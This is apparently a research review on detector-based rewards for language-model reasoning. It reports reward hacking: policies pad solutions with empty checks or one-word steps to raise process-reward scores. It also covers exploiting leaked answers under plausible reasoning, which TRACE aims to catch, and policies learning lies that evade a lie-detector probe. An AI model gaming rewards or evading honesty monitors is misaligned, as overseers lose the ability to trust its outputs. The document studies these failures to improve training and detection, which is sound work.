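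The wrong solutions still contained working behaviours: trying a combination, comparing the result with the target and moving on. The experiment therefore separates good behaviour from right answers. It does not show that developers can safely reward form, because a detector can confuse good behaviour with words that resemble it. Testing the effect of such words alone would need another control group, primed on phrases such as "let me verify" with no verification after them. The reward also came from correct answers throughout. It strengthened backtracking and verification, and weakened two other primed behaviours that were less useful for the puzzle. A detector that rewarded all four would have removed that selection.

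Later work supports the priming result in part. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* confirms that models can correct errors before reinforcement learning, as the priming account requires. But *Inherited, Not Invented* shows that large gains don't require reflective vocabulary, at least in mathematics and for the Qwen and Mistral models it covers. In its experiments, the seeded word "wait" disappeared while accuracy rose. The words themselves probably weren't what helped, but this doesn't refute the priming result, because a model can try and reject combinations without commenting on them.

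### Measuring drift during training

Accuracy on held-out problems is the first thing to track. It drops if the policy collapses, but not if the policy adds empty checks to solutions that stay correct.

The correlation between detector score and correctness is more informative, if the developer computes it at every checkpoint. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's runs, the correlation for stock phrases fell almost to zero. But a correlation pooled across problems can mislead, because models tend to reflect more on hard problems. If a policy gets 90% of easy problems right with few checks and 30% of hard ones right with many, the pooled correlation will be negative even if every check helps. Comparing attempts at the same problem avoids this.

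A planted error gives a more direct test. *Inherited, Not Invented* prepared pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and recorded how often the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. For the OLMo-3 run described above, the results were:

| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

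Before training, the model was 2.4 times as likely to write "wait" after an error as after a correct partial solution. After training, it was 2.9 times as likely. If one in ten partial solutions contained an error, the share of "waits" that followed an error would have been about 21% before training and 24% after. The word became much more common without becoming less informative, so this was not performative drift by the narrower definition. The test covers only planted arithmetic errors and a single training run, but it needs no judge and would work equally well on a run with a reasoning reward.

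Using a judging model to label the reflections is riskier. In the same study, a panel of experts labelled 60 sentences from the start and end of the run, and their labels showed the share of sentences that revised something rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. One judging model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, mainly because it labelled too many sentences as revisions at the start. A second model's labels were close to the experts'. A developer who relies on a judging model should therefore compare its labels with human ones at both ends of training, since its errors can change as the text changes.

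The safer way to test whether a reflective passage contributed to the answer is to cut the solution just before the passage, have the model continue several times without reflecting, and compare the accuracy with that of continuations that include the passage. Deleting the passage from a finished solution does not show whether it contributed, because the lines after it may already contain the corrected number. Replacing the passage with neutral text of the same length shows whether its content mattered or only the extra tokens did.

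Both versions can give misleading results. A model may do worse on edited text simply because it is unfamiliar, which makes the deleted passage seem more useful than it was. If a solution contains three equivalent checks, deleting any one may change nothing even though the model needed at least one of them. Blocking only the marker words is an even weaker test. *Inherited, Not Invented* cites earlier work in which blocking them did little harm to trained models' performance, but a model that can't write "wait" can still check its work by recomputing a sum.

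### Truncation and TRACE

Truncation tests the reasoning as a whole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned it into a score called TRACE, which they designed to catch models that exploit a loophole while writing plausible reasoning. In one of their tests, the correct answer appeared before each question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checking program accepted any negative number. The method has five steps:

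1. Cut the model's reasoning at several points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
2. At each cut, make the model answer immediately. For mathematics, they sampled five answers.
3. Average the reward that these answers earn.
4. Plot the average against the share of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.
5. Flag the response if the area exceeds the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

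The table applies this to three invented responses, all of which end with a rewarded answer. Suppose the average area before training was 0.35.

| Response | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out a hard problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Knows an easy answer, then checks it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

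TRACE passes the first response and correctly flags the second. In one test on mathematics, it had an F1 score close to 1.0, while a much larger model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cheating responses found. On code, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. The length of the reasoning and the KL divergence didn't help detect cheating, because both changed in similar ways in cheating and honest models.

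The third response is a false alarm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that long reasoning on easy problems inflates the score, as do multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess. Both apply to MMLU, so honest DeepSeek-R1 responses there would probably often look suspicious. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold according to how much the score on clean questions has risen since the start of training, but they did not test this.

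To measure drift under a reasoning reward, TRACE must be changed to use correctness alone as the reward in step 3, because cutting the text also removes the phrases that a detector would score. If a solution has 400 tokens and the model can give the right answer from token 300 onwards, the area is 0.25. If training adds 400 tokens of empty checks at the end, the answer is available after 300 of 800 tokens and the area rises to about 0.63. If the same padding comes first, the area falls to about 0.13 and the response looks more laborious than before. The score can therefore detect empty checks added after the answer is available, but not padding added before it.

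The area also rises when a policy gets better and needs less reasoning to reach the answer. Wang and colleagues expect that using the score as a penalty would teach models to cheat in ways that only show up in the full reasoning. If they are right, developers should use the score only as a measurement and leave it out of the reward.

### What observation cannot show

None of these measures identifies the cause of a change. A falling correlation or a growing area under the curve could come from the detector's reward, from easier problems or from the training recipe. Testing only the finished model provides even weaker evidence, because its reflective habits may date from mid-training. Boppana and colleagues attribute performative reasoning to training that rewards correct answers regardless of verbosity, but they didn't vary the reward, and they note that DeepSeek-R1's reward combined several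 components.

To isolate the detector's effect, a developer needs a matched run without the detector's reward. Suppose 60% of reflective passages contain a real check at the start of training, and this share falls to 50% in the matched run and 20% in the run with the detector. If repeated runs give similar figures, the detector's reward accounts for 30 of the 40 points lost. Without the matched run, the developer would have attributed all 40 to it.

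## What changing a threshold can and cannot do in theory

If a detector's reward is causing drift, the simplest response is to raise the score an output needs to earn the reward. A higher threshold makes the reward more selective as long as real checks still score higher than imitations, but it can't restore a difference in scores that training has removed.

### Raising the cut-off

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 for real checks and 1 for imitations, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. With a cut-off of 1.5, the detector passes 69% of real checks and 31% of imitations, a ratio of 2.2. Raising the cut-off to 2.5 reduces these rates to 31% and 7% but improves the ratio to 4.6.

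Training makes high-scoring imitations more common, so the average score of imitations rises. The table shows the same detector as this happens, assuming for simplicity that the average score of real checks stays at 2.

| Average score of imitations | Cut-off | Real checks that pass | Imitations that pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 31% | 2.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 31% | 7% | 4.6 |
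| 1.5 | 2.5 | 31% | 16% | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 4.6 |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | 31% | 31% | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 69% | 84% | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 31% | 50% | 0.6 |

If the gap between the averages halves, a higher cut-off can still restore the ratio of 4.6, but only one real check in 160 then earns a reward. When the averages are equal, the ratio is 1 at every cut-off. If imitations start to score higher than real checks, raising the cut-off favours the imitations.

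The detector's error curve plots the share of real checks that pass against the share of imitations that pass, for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold selects a different point on this curve but adds no information to the detector. Drift changes the curve, and in the example the area under it (the AUROC from the probe experiments) falls from 0.76 to 0.64 when the gap halves, and to 0.5 when the gap closes.

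Even before any drift, a higher cut-off helps only if the detector ranks the highest-scoring checks well. If the imitations' scores had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, a few of them would score very high. The ratio would fall from 1.7 at a cut-off of 1.5 to 1.4 at 2.5 and about 0.15 at 4.5.

With a high cut-off, the policy also has less to learn from, because a group of attempts that all earn the same reward has no effect on it. If half the outputs are real checks and half are imitations, all four attempts in a group earn the same reward 12% of the time at a cut-off of 1.5 and 44% of the time at 2.5.

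### Fixed and percentile cut-offs

With a fixed pass mark, outputs that have already passed earn no extra reward for scoring higher, whereas a percentile cut-off always rewards the highest scorers, however high scores have become.

Suppose the average detector score rises from 1 to 5 during training, while the standard deviation stays at 1. A fixed cut-off of 2.5 passes 7% of outputs at the start and 99% at the end. By then, only about one in forty groups of four outputs contains both a pass and a fail, so there is almost no pressure left to score higher. A cut-off that passes the top fifth of current outputs moves from 1.84 to 5.84. About 59% of groups contain both a pass and a fail throughout, so the pressure doesn't fade. With this cut-off, an output that scores 4 would be exceptional at the start but get no reward at the end.

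Recomputing the cut-off in the word-count reward from the first section could create a race in the same way. If the policy doubled its use of reflective words, a response with just enough of them to meet the old cut-off would lose half a point.

Normalising rewards within a group can have a similar effect without any cut-off. If the reward is the raw detector score and four attempts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, normalising turns these into −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 give the same values, so training still puts full pressure on the policy to raise a score that is already close to its maximum. Applying a fixed pass mark of 0.9 before normalising would remove that pressure, because all four of the higher scores would earn the same reward.

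Percentile cut-offs have an advantage early in training, when a fixed cut-off might pass nothing. A developer could start with a percentile and freeze the cut-off once enough outputs pass. But a frozen cut-off limits only how far the scores rise, and the policy can still reach it through whichever kind of text is easiest to learn.

### Stable and optimal detectors

Retraining the detector changes its error curve, so it can reach combinations of error rates that moving the threshold cannot. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies when repeated retraining converges. In its notation, θ is a predictor's parameters and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using that predictor. Here the predictor is the detector, and D(θ) is the distribution of outputs from a policy trained against it.

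A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower average error on the data that this one produces, so retraining on that data returns the same predictor. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error when each predictor is evaluated on the data it would produce.

The paper illustrates the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Let X be +1 or −1, and take the values

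chance of heads = ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX

forecast = ½ + θX

Starting from θ = 0.2, retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, the stable predictor. For X = 1, it forecasts heads with 75% probability, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal θ is 0.33. Its forecast of 83% is too high, since heads come up only 77% of the time, but using this θ makes the coin more predictable. Its mean squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable predictor.

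A stable detector can be useless as a reward. Suppose imitations are indistinguishable from real checks, and 30% of the policy's outputs are real checks. The most accurate retrained detector gives every output a score of 0.3. All rewards are equal, so the policy stops changing if the KL penalty is negligible, and retraining produces the same detector again. An optimal detector may be no better, because optimality depends on how accurate the scores are, not on how much real checking the policy does. If the policy wrote only imitations, a detector that labelled everything an imitation would make no errors.

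Whether retraining converges depends on three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that D(θ) can move per unit change in θ. The paper measures this movement by how far probability has to travel, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.
- β, the smoothness, is the most that the slope of the loss (the measure of error) can change per unit change in the parameters or the data.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary.

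If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable predictor, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its starting value or less. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and optimal predictors are close together when ε is small compared with γ, provided the loss doesn't change too quickly with the data.

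Without the condition, retraining can cycle without settling. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 and is wrong every time, whereas always predicting ½ would cut the squared error from 1 to ¼. Something similar could happen with a detector that rewards "let me check". The policy fills its text with the phrase, the retrained detector penalises it, and the policy drops it except where a real check follows. The phrase is then informative again, so the next detector rewards it.

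Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) show in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that γ/β is also the exact limit for retraining by small gradient steps. In their experiments, deploying each small update immediately generally worked better when the predictor had little influence on the data, while collecting more examples between updates worked better when its influence was strong. If this carries over, a developer whose policy reacts strongly to the detector should label many outputs before each update.

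### Why a policy in training may break the assumptions

A policy can be very sensitive to small changes in the detector. Suppose two kinds of output are equally likely under the reference model and the KL weight is 0.001. If the detector scores the first kind 0.005 lower than the second, the best policy under the KL penalty produces the first kind 0.7% of the time. If an update raises the first kind's score by 0.01, that share becomes 99.3%. The policy may not get that far between updates, but the theorem requires a weak reaction, and this one is strong.

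The loss must also have a minimum curvature. The loss of a linear probe with a penalty on large weights can meet this requirement, but that of a large neural network generally doesn't. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that retraining can fail without this minimum curvature, even when the predictor has very little influence on the data.

The basic theory also assumes that the environment has no memory. In their survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as the environment reacting to each predictor as if it were the first one deployed. But a policy in training keeps what it learned from earlier detectors, so the same detector could receive quite different outputs at step 10 and step 1,000. The survey also covers a version of the theory with memory, which is closer to a training run.

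### When imitation has a cost

A developer could anticipate gaming when choosing the threshold, rather than retrain after it has happened. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game. A jury publishes a classifier, and a contestant then changes their features only if acceptance is worth more to them than what they give up by changing. The jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

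*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example. People have scores from 1 to 100 and are qualified if they score at least 50. Each point they add takes away a third of the benefit of acceptance, so nobody gains by adding three or more. With a cut-off of 52, people with 50 or 51 points raise their scores and pass, while those with 49 don't. Every decision is correct, but some qualified people have to raise scores that should already have been enough.

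Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted cut-off of this kind is the best rule whenever the cost is separable, meaning it depends only on the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones. The cut-off applies to the cost scale, so the jury has to know what each change costs. For general costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally best classifier can be computationally hard.

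The approach works when gaming the classifier means giving up something valuable. Hardt and colleagues tested it on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where removing a malware link from a spam message defeats the message's purpose. Their classifier did better than a standard one even with a small amount of gaming and only rough estimates of what spammers would lose by changing their messages. A policy loses almost nothing by adding "let me check that". The closest things to a deterrent are any length penalty and the KL penalty, which is negligible at the weight of 0.001 used in the Countdown runs. The threshold would have to be above any score that an imitation could reach, and real checks might not reach it either.

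### When a scoring rule rewards real effort

In this game every feature change is gaming, but a developer hopes the reward will improve the policy. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) examine when a scoring rule leads to real effort. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several activities. Each activity raises one or more features, and the rule turns the features into a score.

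Their main example is a student with a test and homework. Suppose an hour of study adds two points to each, an hour of cheating adds three to the test, and an hour of copying adds three to the homework. If only the test counts, the student does best by cheating. If both count equally, an hour of study earns four points, and an hour of cheating or copying earns three.

The general condition depends on how little effort other activities need to replace the wanted one. Let κ be the least total effort, divided in any way among the activities, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of the wanted effort. It is never more than 1, because one unit of the wanted effort always meets this requirement. Matching an hour of study takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying, or 80 minutes in total, so κ = 1. If an hour of study added only one point to each mark, 20 minutes of cheating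 and 20 of copying would match it, and κ would be ⅔.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if κ < 1, no rule that rewards higher features can induce the wanted effort. If κ = 1, a weighted sum of the features can, given suitable weights. By their definition, a rule rewards higher features only if raising some feature always improves the score, which excludes a hard cut-off because its reward is flat on either side. But a cut-off also fails when κ < 1 if the agent prefers to spend less effort, since gaming produces the same features with less effort.

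A detector of stock phrases probably fails this condition. Suppose a real check takes 40 tokens and an empty one with the same detector score takes 8. Then κ is at most 0.2, and changing the threshold does not affect it. Scoring the final answer as well can raise κ to 1, if real checking takes the fewest tokens of any way to make right answers more likely.

Even then, the weights have to be right. If the real check adds 0.05 to the chance of a right answer, the answer needs more than 80 times the weight of the phrase before tokens used for real checking raise the reward more than tokens used for empty checks. At that ratio, a developer might as well drop the phrase reward. A second feature is more useful when the wanted effort raises both features and each kind of gaming raises only one, as with the test and homework.

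The analogy fits less well if the policy has plenty of room to write, because it can then include both real and empty checks. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the question to features that affect one another and to agents who don't fully know the classifier. It finds that designing a suitable classifier can be computationally difficult even with full information.

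### Randomised cut-offs

Making the benefit of gaming uncertain can also deter it. In an example from Braverman and Garg, half the population has feature 1 and is unqualified, and the other half has feature 2 and is qualified. Moving from feature 1 to feature 2 cancels half the benefit of acceptance. With a deterministic rule, the classifier can be at most 50% accurate, because if it accepts only feature 2, everyone with feature 1 moves. If the classifier instead accepts feature 2 always and feature 1 half the time, moving brings no net gain, so nobody moves and accuracy rises to 75%.

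*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proves that the best randomised classifier is never less accurate than the best fixed one. But the benefit depends on the cost of gaming. If the cost of moving in the example were only 0.01, the chances of acceptance could differ by only 0.01, and accuracy would be 50.5%. Imitation is about that easy for a language model. Training also averages over many samples, so a cut-off drawn at random between 1 and 3 acts much like a reward that rises gradually over that range. That reward would still push the policy towards higher-scoring imitations.

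Randomisation also works only if the jury commits to it. Once nobody is gaming, the jury can increase its accuracy by going back to a sharp cut-off, and the gaming then returns. Braverman and Garg prove that the jury has this incentive whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed one. A developer can commit by leaving the training code unchanged. A threshold that the program keeps adjusting to fit the latest outputs would automatically break this commitment.

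Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the features as an alternative, because withholding information is easier to commit to than ignoring it. In some of their examples, the noise makes the jury's decisions more accurate.

### Whether retraining can recover the right signal

The strongest theoretical case for updating the detector comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. It concerns predictions that influence the outcome they predict. For example, a video platform gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time, so people watch them for longer. Hardt assumes that, on average,

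outcome = α × f* + β × h

where f* is a signal that doesn't depend on the predictor, such as the quality of the video, and h is the current prediction. The weights α and β measure the strength of the signal and of the feedback, so β no longer means smoothness. Retraining on squared error, with a penalty of weight δ on large predictions, gives

new prediction = (α × f* + β × h) / (1 + δ)

If α is positive, this converges to a multiple of f* whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A large enough δ therefore ensures convergence under feedback of any fixed strength, whereas earlier results required weak feedback.

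For example, suppose the stable signal is 1 for a real check and 0 for an imitation, with α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty. A detector that starts by scoring real checks 0.2 and imitations 1.0 scores them 0.57 and 0.53 after six rounds of retraining, and 0.92 and 0.10 after 22. It learns to rank real checks above imitations even though the signal has only a ninth of the weight of the feedback.

Whether this helps a developer depends mainly on where the labels come from. If reliable people judge whether each check is real, and the detector reads the whole text, the labels don't depend on the detector's earlier scores. Then β is 0, and in theory one round of retraining on enough data is sufficient, however much the policy's outputs have changed. The labels do depend on those scores when the detector, or a judging model influenced by it, supplies some of them. If there are no independent labels,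 α is 0 and retraining can reproduce the detector's errors. Shao and colleagues updated their proof verifier without human labels in its last two rounds. This is a borderline case, because the verifier's repeated analyses provide a stable signal only to the extent that they catch faults independently of its existing errors.

Hardt's results on language models that learn from their own output suggest that keeping old labels from the detector makes recovery from an initial error impractically slow. Suppose people supply 10% of the labels in each round and the current detector supplies the rest. If the developer trains only on the latest round, the error shrinks by a tenth each round and falls to about a tenth of its initial size after 22 rounds. If the developer also keeps all earlier labels, the error after t rounds shrinks roughly as t to the power −0.1, and the same reduction takes on the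 order of ten billion rounds.

The detector must also be able to measure the signal. If it only counts phrases, the relevant quantity is the share of outputs with a given phrase that contain a real check, and the policy can change that share. Once imitations match real checks on everything the detector measures, new labels can't help it tell them apart. The feedback may also be negative, since rewarding a phrase can encourage empty uses of it. With α × f* = 1, β = −1.5 and no penalty, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.63, then 0.06, and the swings keep growing. Raising δ above 0.5 would stop this. Hardt's alternative method, which rescales the predictions to a fixed size after each round, has a guarantee only for positive feedback.

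Uneven feedback can reverse the ranking of real checks and imitations. Suppose the stable part of the outcome is 0.1 for real checks and 0.05 for imitations, and the feedback is 0.2 for real checks and 0.8 for imitations. Without a penalty, retraining settles at 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for real checks and 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 for imitations. With δ = 4, it settles at about 0.021 and 0.012, which restores the correct order. The theory also requires every kind of output to keep appearing, but a policy that has almost stopped writing real checks gives the detector few examples of them to learn from.

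These results favour updating a detector if the developer has fresh, independent labels and the detector can read enough to use them. They don't support moving the threshold alone. But an updated detector may need a new threshold, because retraining with a penalty recovers the signal's direction but not its scale. With α = 0.1, β = 2 and δ = 4, an output whose true signal is 1 gets a score of about 0.03. This change of scale doesn't affect rewards normalised within a group, but a threshold left at 0.5 would reject every output.

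## Experiments on where a fixed threshold is set

Moving a threshold along a detector's error curve changes which outputs earn a reward, but adds no information. Deng and colleagues' reward for reflective words is a simple case, because its threshold only stops the words from disappearing.

### A floor under a word count

Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They rewarded correctness and brevity, and added the reflection reward given in the first section:

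R = min(0, D / D₀.₂ − 1)

D is the density of reflective words such as "wait" and "but". In the training data, the threshold D₀.₂ was one such word per 225 tokens, so a 900-token solution needs at least four to avoid a penalty. Without the formula's cap at zero, twelve would earn +2, twice the reward for a correct answer.

Once every attempt in a group is above the floor, the reflection reward no longer affects the update, whereas a reward that grew with every word would keep pushing the density up.

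The table shows accuracy and response length at different settings of the floor. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics tests, with responses limited to 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. Length is for the 16,000-token limit.

| Reward | Accuracy, 8,000 | Accuracy, 16,000 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.1% | 80.4% | 100% |
| Correctness only | 76.0% | 81.2% | 102% |
| Correctness and brevity | 75.1% | 76.9% | 57% |
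| With a floor at D₀.₁ (one word per 299 tokens) | 77.4% | 80.8% | 80% |
| With a floor at D₀.₂ (one per 225) | 78.7% | 81.6% | 84% |
| With a floor at D₀.₄ (one per 157) | 76.2% | 81.0% | 97% |

Having a floor mattered more than how high it was set. On GSM8K, a large set of school problems, the brevity reward lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 86.0%, and adding the floor at D₀.₂ raised it to 93.0%. The floor at D₀.₄ removed nearly all the saving in length for no clear gain. Deng and colleagues say that a higher floor trades efficiency for accuracy, but their averages don't show a gain in accuracy. The small lead of D₀.₂ over D₀.₄ at the larger limit comes entirely from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, so it isn't reliable either.

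The policy did not fill its answers with reflective words. On GSM8K it wrote one such word per 105 tokens before training, and one per 814 after training with the brevity reward alone. With the floor at D₀.₂ and a brevity reward given only for correct answers, it wrote one per 142. That run had the best overall result, with 82.1% accuracy at 72% of the original length.

A reflective word counts towards the floor whether or not it introduces a check. In a 900-token solution with two such words, adding one more "but" raises the reward by 0.25. Cutting the solution to 450 tokens while keeping both words removes the penalty entirely.

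The gain in accuracy shows that the floor preserved something useful, but this could have been the length of the working rather than the checking. Two other published methods shortened the same starting model's output to 71% and 76% of its original length, with accuracies of 79.2% and 80.5%, so length alone probably doesn't explain the 82.1% accuracy, though those models also differed in their training.

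Deng and colleagues also had a larger model find where each solution first stated its answer, and removed the text after it. Before training, this cut 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. After training with the floor, it cut 19% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. They take the text the trained model still writes after its first answer as a sign that it kept its ability to reflect, but checking that serves no purpose would also produce such text.

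A floor is also useful only if the policy already has good behaviour to preserve. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the credits and penalties in a reward for intermediate progress separately. With credits only, credited events rose from 8.6 to 17.3 per episode between the first and second halves of training, while success fell from 17% to 14%. Using only penalties avoided this inflation, but success stayed near 3%.

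### Limiting what extra steps can earn

Adding up a process reward model's scores creates the same incentive as an uncapped word count, because every extra step can increase the total. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH benchmark when they combined the step scores with a reward for correct answers. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some just a single word or an emoji. The step scores for one solution totalled 146, although no step could earn more than 1.

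They proposed two rules. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and discards anything above zero:

step reward = min(score − η, 0)

Clip has the same form as the floor under the word count. Suppose the threshold η is 0.9 and three steps score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40. Their rewards are 0, 0 and −0.5. Twenty more easy steps scoring 0.95 each would add 19 to a plain sum of the scores, but nothing to the total reward under Clip.

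The second rule, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step receives its full score, and the final step receives nothing because the outcome check already covers it. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, their rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8, which add up to 0.9. The later scores cancel, so the total always equals the first step's score, however many steps follow.

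The table gives accuracy on MATH, first when the model always chose its likeliest next token and then when it sampled.

| Reward | Likeliest token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correctness only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With plain step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| With normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| With Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
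| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Both rules prevented the collapse, whereas normalising the scores only delayed it. The evidence that the repaired step scores did better than a reward for correctness alone is much weaker. The best gain in the first column is 0.9 points, about one standard error for a test of 5,000 problems. In further runs on six models of up to 7 billion parameters, the combined rule usually beat correctness alone, which makes a small benefit more plausible.

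Gao, Xu and colleagues also padded correct solutions by hand to compare Clip and Delta with two older remedies, a fixed penalty per step and rewards normalised by length. Under either older remedy, some padded solutions still scored higher than the originals. Clip and Delta limited the reward that padding could add.

However, both rules influence how a policy writes its solutions. Clip never rewards a good step, so a policy can avoid penalties by writing fewer steps. Delta's total reward depends on the opening step, so a policy can gain by starting with a step that scores highly. In the paper's example, the process reward model gave "Understand pattern" a score of 0.98. The reward for correct answers has to counteract both incentives.

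Later work tested related rules rather than these two, and found that limiting one kind of excess can produce another. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) set a solution's value to the score of its worst step, so adding an easy step could not raise it. This rule matched the accuracy of training on correct answers, or came close, in 30% of the training steps. Summing the scores instead made training collapse at the start and led policies to plan without solving the problem, which the worst-step rule avoided. But they also report other policies that wrote only one step or none.

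Rewarding a solution by its lowest step score can encourage such short solutions. If each step has a 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has a 65% chance of containing at least one, while a one-step solution has only a 10% chance. Tiwari and colleagues also used the lowest step score as the reward in the run where the policy ended up writing a single sentence. Cheng and colleagues changed their baseline calculation to address part of this problem. They got their best model by adding outcome checks for a tenth of the training data.

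*ScalePRM* (2025) reports that some reward rules led to too many steps and others to too few. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up 60%, the number of steps kept rising. Padding can raise the average, since three steps scoring 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67, and adding three easy steps that each score 1 raises that to 0.83. Another rule, which divided the step rewards by the number of steps, led to single-step solutions unless the researchers added a step penalty.

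A developer could also give no extra reward for a longer correct opening when the solution later goes wrong. *Cliff* (2026), whose method is based on the first mistake in a solution, derives the condition for this and sets the relevant credit to zero in its main experiments. But it notes that a longer opening may contain real progress, which only the judge's verdict can distinguish from padding.

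That verdict can also be wrong. In a case study in *PAPO* (2026), a model trained only on a process reward fell to 2.4% on OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems. On one number theory problem, all three sampled responses drifted to the same unrelated exercise. The text stayed well formatted and looked mathematical, qualities that the judging model rated highly, according to the paper.

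### How detection rates affect training

The studies so far changed what a policy could gain from a detector, but didn't measure how often the detector was wrong. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied their detector's error rates directly. It detects lies rather than reasoning, so the results are an analogy, though a close one.

The experiments used a new dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question about it, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the background describes an incident with an app, and a company's finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with it. An answer counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts the background.

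The detector is a probe on the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fitted to 5% of the examples. At a threshold that flagged one truthful answer in 1,000 (the false positive rate), it caught about 68% of the deceptive answers (the true positive rate). At a threshold that flagged one truthful answer in 100, it caught about 91%. Catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of the truthful answers.

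Cundy and Gleave then simulated cheap reviewers who prefer a lie unless the detector flags it. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. An expensive reviewer examined every flagged answer, so a truthful answer flagged by mistake still received 1. A formula converted these values into how often each answer won a comparison, and an undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time. For a detected lie, the formula gives 12%, although the paper reports 5%. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning, so the policy never received the detector's scores directly.

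If a policy lied without regard to which lies would pass, its average reward at a true positive rate of t would be

2t₀ − t, where t₀ = 1 − t

or 2 − 3t. Honesty would then pay better once the detector caught a third of the lies. In practice, the detector had to catch far more. Below a true positive rate of about 70%, policies trained by reinforcement learning gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. The paper's figures for the turning point range from about 60% to 75%. The difference from one third arises because training can favour the lies that the detector misses.

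On 100 test prompts, the policy trained with the detector's threshold set for a 95% true positive rate lied in 8% of its answers, while the policy trained at a 57% rate lied in 93%. The original Llama model had lied in 22%, so training with the stricter threshold made it more honest.

In the second policy, drift had moved most lies below the threshold used in training. Many of these lies still scored well above truthful answers, so the detector's scores still held some information about which answers were lies. A lower threshold could have caught these lies, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

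### The KL penalty and the training method

At a true positive rate of about 70%, the result depended on the weight of the KL penalty. With weights below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and with higher weights the share of lies fell towards zero. At a true positive rate of about 90%, the weight made much less difference.

The penalty helped because the reference model rarely lied, so a policy close to it was also honest. It would protect real checking only if the reference model already checked its work. Cundy and Gleave's default weight was 0.1, a hundred times the weight in the Countdown runs. They doubt that penalties this strong are practical for training frontier reasoning models.

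They attribute the policy's honesty at 90% detection mostly to the reward model, which was trained on too few undetected lies to learn to recognise them, even though the labelling scheme still gave those lies the highest value. When they trained a reward model on the exact values instead of the comparisons, it learned the scheme better, and the policy became honest only when the true positive rate was above about 75%, instead of about 60%. A threshold that works with one reward model may therefore be too lenient with a more capable one. Tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed low deception above 90% detection at every size, but the results at lower rates varied too much to show a trend.

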